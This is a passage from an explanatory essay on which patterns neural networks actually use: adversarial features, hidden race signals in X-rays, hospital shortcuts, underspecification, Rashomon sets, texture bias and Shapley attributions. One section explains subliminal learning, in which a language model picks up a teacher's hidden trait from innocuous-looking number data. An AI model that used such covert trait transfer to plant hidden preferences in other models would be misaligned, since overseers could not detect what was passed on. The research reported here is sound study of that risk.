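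Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave small networks an artificial task in which every input counts as evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This let them recompute the right answer after any alteration. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between stored features (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical). No input in this task is a fragile clue, so the fragility came from how the network stored features.

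These experiments also gave an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks on one network also worked on another. Strong correlations among the inputs forced the networks into almost the same arrangement, and the transfer rate rose to 98%. The data therefore still play an important role, because they determine which features overlap.

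Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is always the cause. They trained image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer before the output, and compared an attack's side effects on other categories with the effects predicted from the overlaps. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the correlation was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was 0.16. In classifiers without a narrow layer, it was 0.79 when the researchers strongly penalised large weights, because these networks used only a few of their available dimensions.

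Superposition might also explain the results of the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as a theoretical possibility, that the alterations activate overlapping mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, and that a new classifier can learn from these mixtures. What looks like noise to us would then be a combination of patterns that might each be quite ordinary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. His toy model again compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, but he designates 30 as robust and 70 as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of rarity he tried. At two of these, ordinary training dropped none. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

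Much of this result follows from how Elimadi built the data. He multiplied features by 6.0 to make them robust or by 0.2 to make them non-robust. His attacks could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 in total. That is several times the largest value a non-robust feature can have, but only a fraction of a typical robust one. Dropping a non-robust feature also adds little to the loss, which is the squared error, because a feature that never exceeds 0.2 contributes at most 0.04. The network reconstructs its input and predicts no labels, so "non-robust" here just means faint. Elimadi calls his set-up an approximation and says that real models are the next step. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards faint features when attacks can swamp them, but not that the invisible features of photographs are of this kind.

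### Race in medical images

Adversarial examples are artificial, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes an invisible pattern in ordinary hospital images. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which radiologists generally believe nobody can tell from an X-ray. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. They reached up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

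The team then tested a series of explanations. In some tests, they measured how well a suspected clue predicted race without the image. In others, they removed the clue and measured how well race could still be predicted from the image.

| Suspected clue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
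| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 in two collections |
| Disease | Use only images with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94 and 0.96 in two collections |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Predict race from all of these together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The networks also performed well when all their images came from one hospital or one type of machine. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. The tests are also limited, because an image may contain much more information about a patient's build than a single number such as body-mass index. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such clues could partly explain the networks' performance.

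They had no more success in finding where in the image the information lies. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Reducing the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed larger structures and kept fine texture, performance stayed high even on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

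Later studies have put more weight on circumstances that differ between groups of patients. In *RadDiff* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, then used a system that describes in words how two sets of images differ. They attribute the classifier's success largely to non-biological factors. A difference between two sets of images shows that a clue is in the data, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier uses it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research that found the position from which the X-ray was taken to be a major contributor. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race were weaker, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. Velichkovska,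 Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

These findings partly explain the signal, but they don't reduce it to one clue that someone could remove. Race here is a social category that patients report about themselves, so the label may not correspond to any single physical property. Many weak clues could add up to a strong one, as the 10,000 points did in the brightness example.

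Predicting a patient's race is different from using it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and her co-authors write that AI models appear to use race in diagnosis, citing earlier studies that found different error rates for different racial groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reviews research that suggests otherwise. In that research, diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, and the differences in error rates tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. The networks in Gichoya's 2022 study learned to predict race because they were trained on race labels. A network trained to detect pneumonia may encode the same information but make little or no use of it.

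### Traits that pass through numbers

Language models can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on these replies, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

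Cloud and his colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to start from the same model. Their theoretical explanation is that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves its parameters towards the teacher's if both started with the same parameters. Later experiments support a weaker version of the claim. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number lists from a Qwen model. A student based on the same Qwen model answered "cat" 57% to 80% of the time, while a student based on Llama, a different model, did so a few percent of the time, up from 0 in 1,000 answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which varied initial weights, training text, size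 and design separately, found that teacher and student need not share any of them.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student based on the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student based on a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special training.

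The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instruction that tells the model what it is. A Qwen student trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instruction was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none, compared with 8.9% before training. Their experiments do not cover the OpenAI models on which Cloud's team saw the strongest effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

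The pattern in the numbers is partly an ordinary regularity. At a few places in the lists, a teacher that favours cats tends to write a different digit from one that favours another animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which leaving these places out of the training mostly removed the effect. Anyone with access to both teachers could find the places and count the digits, but could not tell from the counts that the difference had anything to do with cats.

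The connection with cats seems to lie in the model's parameters. The same paper cites evidence that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding a vector (a fixed set of numbers) to the teacher's activations. The vector makes "cat" more likely as an answer and, as a side effect, changes some of the digits. A student that starts from the same model can learn to reproduce those digits by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. A different model may learn the same digits without changing its favourite animal. People therefore can't find the preference just by counting the digits, because the digits' connection with cats depends on the model.

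The pattern in the digits carries information about the teacher but none about cats, whereas the invisible features in CIFAR-10 help to predict whether an untouched photograph shows a cat. What passes between the models may also be less specific than a preference for cats. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite instead. Nief and his colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, a large weasel whose English name begins with "wolv".

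## Why accuracy does not show which pattern a model uses

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test pictures kept out of training. These normally come from the same source as the training pictures. If two patterns always occur together in that source, accuracy cannot show which of them the model uses.

Suppose a model receives two numbers for each picture. The first, s, is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a cow and 0 if it doesn't. The second, g, is 1 if the background is grass and 0 if it is anything else. The model computes

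output = a·s + b·g

and answers "cow" if the output is above 0.5. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass and no other picture shows any grass, so s and g are always equal. Any model with a + b = 1 then gives exactly 1 for every cow and exactly 0 for everything else. The models differ only when shape and background disagree:

| Weights (a, b) | Cow on grass | No cow, no grass | Cow on a beach | Empty meadow |
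|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model is right about both new pictures and the second is wrong about both. The third scores exactly at the cut-off, so a slight change in either weight could change its answer. Weights of 3 and −2 would also fit the training pictures perfectly, although grass counts as evidence against a cow in that model. A larger test set from the same source would not distinguish these models, because they would all score 100% on it.

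### Shortcuts in medical images

The model with weights (0, 1) relies on a shortcut, because grass gives the right answer for every training and test picture but the wrong one for a cow on a beach. Many of the best-documented shortcuts come from medicine, where hospitals differ in how they take images and in how ill their patients are.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and the software that labelled its X-rays applied the label more liberally. On new X-rays from the two institutions together, the network reached an AUC of 0.931, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is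 perfect ranking. On X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training images, the AUC was 0.815.

When tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, the same network reached only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, which suggested that it may have relied partly on differences between the hospitals. Giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score improves the result on the combined set, because most of the pneumonia cases come from that hospital, but it doesn't help rank patients within one hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined set.

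The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the token was not essential.

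The X-rays contained information about the hospital, but the pneumonia network might still have ignored it. To find out, Zech and his colleagues built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both institutions, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set but was only 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the two rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the results are what one would expect if the network used the hospital whenever doing so lowered the loss.

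Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards, where pneumonia was more common, or from the emergency department. The researchers noticed only by looking through the images themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

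During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on even more lopsided data, with X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections therefore matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a training set of this kind. Their positive examples came from 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative examples came from the NIH. The network did well on new images from the same collections but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

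To find out what the model was using, DeGrave and his colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers and the edges of the image. They then trained other networks to make an X-ray from one group resemble those from the other, and these networks also changed the markers and the edges. Finally, they swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

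A drop in performance at a new hospital is often the first sign of a shortcut, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from the X-rays in both of the datasets they studied. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies partly on sex will do well in both. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, which is visible on X-rays, so a network that detected tubes might score well at every hospital and still miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet.

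In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague chose tasks in which success would be suspicious. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how they trained networks on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the networks' accuracy moderate. The researchers attribute the result to clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. Removing these clues helped only marginally, because the networks then learned others that they had not used before. The knees themselves may have contributed a little by indicating the patient's sex, since men tend to have larger knees and to drink more beer.

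More recent work looks for shortcuts by systematically changing the images. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, covers different parts of medical images. If a network can still diagnose a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something other than the lungs. This method produced strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The accuracy figures for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of shortcuts, but the study cautions that a network may rely on the correct region of the eye and still use the wrong feature of it. *RoentMod* makes artificial changes to chest X-rays so that researchers can find and correct shortcuts. Developers now often build several medical systems on one large pretrained model, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that all of them can inherit its shortcuts.

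### Underspecification

Using the hospital improved the pneumonia network's accuracy on the combined test set, but in the cow example, a model that used only shape was just as accurate as one that used grass. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training source. Even if one of these models uses the intended pattern, the procedure does not ensure that training will produce that model.

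One of their examples has only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case numbers determine this difference, but not β or D individually. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

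Nobody can work out the alternatives this way for neural networks, so D'Amour and his colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was little help in predicting its score on pixelated ones.

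Even on ordinary pictures, two equally accurate copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet test set on average, and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

These differences show that the copies process images differently, but not which patterns each one uses. An experiment with the language model BERT examined a specific pattern, gender stereotypes. The researchers trained BERT five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to the task of rating how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seed. They tested whether each of the 100 models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States varied from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, while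 their scores on the similarity task varied only from 0.87 to 0.90. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, but it was almost impossible to tell this from their task scores.

### The range of dependence across good models

Retraining produces only a small sample of the models that would do equally well. Statisticians have tried to describe all of them at once. Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best:

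R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration and L is a model's expected loss. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a slightly more general definition that allows any chosen reference model in place of the best one. They measure how much a model f depends on one input by scrambling that input, which means swapping its values among the examples so that they no longer say anything about the label. Model reliance is the ratio

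MR(f) = loss with the input scrambled ÷ ordinary loss

A model reliance of 1 means that the model does not depend on the input, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

In the cow example, the ordinary loss was zero, which makes the ratio undefined. So suppose that random variation in the labels gives every model with a + b = 1 an average squared error of 0.1, and that half the pictures show cows. Scrambling the shape input changes its value in half the pictures, and each change moves the output by a, so the average squared error rises by a²/2. With weights (1, 0), the error rises from 0.1 to 0.6, a ratio of 6. With (0.5, 0.5) the ratio is 2.25, and with (0, 1) it is 1. If the weights must lie between 0 and 1, the model class reliance on shape runs from 1 to 6, so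 an accurate model may depend heavily on shape or not at all.

If the backgrounds in the training pictures were random, only the model with weights (1, 0) would reach the lowest loss, and the range would shrink to the single value 6. Accuracy would then show that the model uses shape. In general, good accuracy does not show that a model uses an input unless every accurate model has to use it.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a real example. The credit-scoring company FICO released data with 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan. Several kinds of model do about equally well, but they rely on the three inputs below to very different degrees:

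| Model | Accuracy | Reliance on an external risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

An analyst who fitted only the logistic regression would conclude that the use of revolving credit matters most of the three, while one who fitted only the additive model would conclude that it doesn't matter at all. Both would be right about their own model but wrong to treat the result as a fact about borrowers.

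Researchers can use the same idea to study a model they are not allowed to inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm for predicting reoffending. They considered a broad class of models that could predict its scores fairly well and asked how heavily any of them could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one model in their class that predicts the scores fairly well relies on these factors as much as COMPAS does.

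Fisher and his colleagues left open how to calculate model class reliance for neural networks. This gap is serious because *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) argues that the Rashomon effect is even stronger in models with many more parameters.

### Rudin's argument for simpler models

Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that this is often false because of the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the existence of many equally accurate models. If there are many such models, some of them may be easy to understand.

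In her argument, each model is a point in a space where similar models lie close together. She assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that behaves much like it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are about as accurate as the best complex one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops the theory behind this, aiming to show that a simple model exists before anyone starts the difficult search for it.

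Rudin expects large Rashomon sets when the outcomes are noisy. Of two people with the same credit history, one may default and the other repay, so no model can predict defaults almost perfectly, and many models end up about equally good. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with only seven end points that was about 72% accurate, as good as the neural network and the boosted trees. The search took eight seconds. FICO had supplied the data for a competition whose organisers thought that no model could be both this accurate and easy to interpret.

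The argument is much weaker for photographs and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the labels have little noise and the Rashomon set may be small. The other assumption may fail too, because a short list of rules about the brightness of individual pixels is unlikely to approximate a good image classifier. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in these fields. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives more reason for hope, citing image networks that classify a new picture by comparing it with earlier cases and are as accurate as unconstrained ones. But someone who learns that a picture resembles an earlier case may still not know which similarities the network used.

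Where a simple model exists, it can replace an opaque one, but it doesn't reveal which patterns the opaque one used. A simple model can also rely on a shortcut, although people are then more likely to notice. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, so they were able to help her team find problems in the data.

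### What tips training towards one pattern

When several patterns work equally well, the details of training determine which ones a model uses. In the cow example, the two inputs are equal in every training picture, so each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start at 0, training ends at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (0.8, 0), it ends at (0.9, 0.1), and if they start at (0, 0.8), it ends at (0.1, 0.9). The initial weights therefore determine whether the model will recognise a cow on a beach.

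The strength of a signal also affects how much weight the model gives it. Suppose the background input is 2 instead of 1 whenever there is grass, perhaps because the grass fills most of the picture. Each training step now changes the background weight b twice as much as the shape weight a. If both weights start at zero, training ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. A cow on a beach scores 0.2 and an empty meadow scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the model gets both wrong, although shape was just as reliable as background in training.

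A real network has millions of weights that affect one another, and nobody can trace why it uses one pattern rather than another this way. Researchers can still vary one part of the training and observe the result. In the pneumonia experiment, the decisive factor was how strongly the hospital predicted the label. Changing only the random seed changed ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated pictures. The training recipe also matters, including in a dispute about whether image classifiers rely on texture.

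### The dispute over texture

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, apply the same small filters across the whole image. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. They had people and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify the pictures, and reported that the networks tended to go by texture while people tended to go by shape. Many researchers have used the same test since.

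Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to several features of the experiment. The software spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which made the texture signal stronger than the shape signal. The texture also included colours and pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each object, which may have nudged them towards judging by shape.

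They also argue that a forced choice between two patterns measures preference rather than reliance. A cow classifier with weights of 0.6 for shape and 0.4 for background would classify by shape whenever the two conflicted. Anyone who saw only its answers might conclude that it ignored the background.

Burgert and his colleagues instead weakened one kind of pattern at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. They disrupted large-scale shape by cutting each picture into a grid of 9 squares and shuffling them, and small-scale shape by doing the same with 36 squares. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture and converted the pictures to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people viewed the same pictures, each for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

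| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Small-scale shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and his colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on small-scale shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and number of parameters, so the large gap between them must come from their training. The researchers suggest that the modern recipe's longer training and more varied alterations of the pictures make a network more likely to use a wider range of patterns.

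Their test also has a weakness, because the alterations were not equally severe. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. The bigger drop in accuracy when small-scale shape was disrupted may partly reflect the bigger change to the pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration isolates one kind of pattern perfectly and that shuffling adds artificial edges that could confuse a network. Comparing networks with people is safer, since both faced the same alterations. The network with basic training lost far more accuracy than people did when small-scale shape was disrupted, but it also lost far more when texture was reduced.

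Both results suggest that these networks depend on small details more than people do. The two sides may be describing much the same behaviour and disagreeing partly about whether to call those details texture or shape. If the textures in the 2019 pictures included pieces of outline, a network that relied on small-scale shape would have appeared to prefer texture.

Burgert and his colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. So two people who disagree about which patterns ResNet-50 uses may both be right if they are describing networks trained on different kinds of images.

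## How much weight a model gives to each relationship

Researchers may struggle to say how heavily a given trained network relies on shape, texture or other features, even though they can read every parameter. A parameter in a deep network does not measure a feature's importance the way a coefficient in a simple model can.

### Why parameters are not weightings

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the linear model

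score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

where both amounts are in units of £10,000. Another £10,000 of debt lowers the score by 3, whoever the applicant is, so the coefficient is a weight in the ordinary sense. Comparing coefficients makes sense only if the scales are comparable. If the bank recorded income in single pounds, its coefficient would be 0.0002, although the model would give everyone the same score as before.

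Now take a network with one hidden neuron, meaning a neuron between the inputs and the output:

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both inputs have a weight of 1. If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 does not change the output, but if x₂ is 1, the same change raises the output by 1. The influence of x₁ depends on x₂, so one cannot say how much x₁ matters without specifying the example.

The size of a single weight can also be arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two ways to change a network's parameters without changing its outputs. One is to multiply everything entering a neuron by a positive number and divide everything leaving it by that number. A neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 has the same effect as one with weights of 200 and 0.03. The other is to reorder the neurons in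 a layer, along with their connections, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works in any such network, whereas rescaling works if the neurons use the rule that turns negative numbers into zero but not if they use some smoother rules.

Rescaling does not change the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, since 2 × 3 and 200 × 0.03 are both 6. Multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products would therefore give a total that rescaling does not change. However, that total would include paths through inactive neurons, which contribute nothing to the output, and which neurons are inactive depends on the example. There are also too many paths to list, since a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has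 a quadrillion from each input to the output.

### Attribution methods

A computer can find the total over all active paths without listing them. For a network that turns negative values into zero, this total is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes very slightly. The gradient is the simplest attribution, a score meant to measure how much one part of the input contributed to a model's output. For a photograph, the gradients at all the pixels form a saliency map.

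Gradients can be close to zero even for inputs that matter. If a classifier is already almost certain that a picture shows a cow, a slight change to the cow may barely affect the output. One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the value of the input. Another, called Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black picture and gradually turns it into the real one. It scores each input by multiplying the input's total change by its average gradient along the way.

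A more direct approach is to remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers do this for a language model: they mask or replace a word in the prompt and measure how much the probability of the response changes. This approach can miss inputs that duplicate one another. If a picture shows two cows, removing either one leaves the answer "cow" unchanged, so both cows get a score of zero.

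Shapley values deal with duplicates by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players, and a popular software package called SHAP applies them to models. The Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are available. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, so φⱼ is the average change in the output when j arrives. In the picture with two cows, whichever cow comes first changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other changes nothing, so each scores 0.5.

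The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output when no inputs are available. With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets of inputs, so in practice the software estimates the scores from a sample of those sets.

### A worked example with two answers

A model usually cannot run with inputs missing, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the inputs outside S. The interventional rule keeps the inputs in S fixed and draws the others from their usual distribution, ignoring any connection with S. The conditional rule draws the others only from examples that match the inputs in S. In both cases, v(S) is the model's average output over these draws.

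*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the choice matters using the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with an equal chance of being 0 or 1. The task is to explain the output at (1, 1), which is 1.

| Available inputs | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
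| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. When x₂ is 1, the interventional rule still sets x₁ to 0 or 1 with equal chance, while the conditional rule sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ must be 1 whenever x₂ is.

Under the interventional rule, adding x₁ raises the average by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and adding x₂ never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under the conditional rule, whichever input comes first raises the average by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each input's Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

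The interventional values show whether the output would change if someone changed one input and left the other alone, while the conditional values measure how much learning an input helps someone predict the output. Suppose x₁ is high income, x₂ is living in a rich neighbourhood, and the model decides who gets a loan. Moving to a rich neighbourhood without earning more doesn't improve an applicant's chance of a loan, as x₂'s interventional score of 0 indicates. An auditor who wants to know whether loans go mainly to rich neighbourhoods may prefer the conditional score.

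Janzing and his colleagues argue for the interventional rule because the aim is to explain what the program does with its inputs. They point out that SHAP's creators proposed the conditional rule in theory but approximated it with the interventional one because that was easier to compute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds drawbacks in both. The conditional rule requires a second model of how the inputs are related. The interventional rule runs the model on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. A trained network's output on such combinations may be as arbitrary as the cow classifier's for a cow on a beach.

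The interventional rule is better for finding out which patterns a model uses, because the conditional rule gives credit to x₂ even though the model ignores it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree when the inputs are independent.

Shapley values can mislead even then. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describe models for which the exact scores are zero for an input that decides the answer and not zero for inputs that are irrelevant to it. A small case shows how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the model's outputs be:

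| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), changing x₁ would lower the output from 1 to 0, while changing x₂ would have no effect. The average output is 1.5. If x₁ comes first, it lowers the average to 1, a change of −0.5. If x₂ comes first, it lowers the average to 0.5, and adding x₁ then raises it by 0.5. The two changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0. x₂ scores −0.5 because of its effect when x₁ is 0, even though x₁ is 1 here.

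### Testing saliency maps on ruined networks

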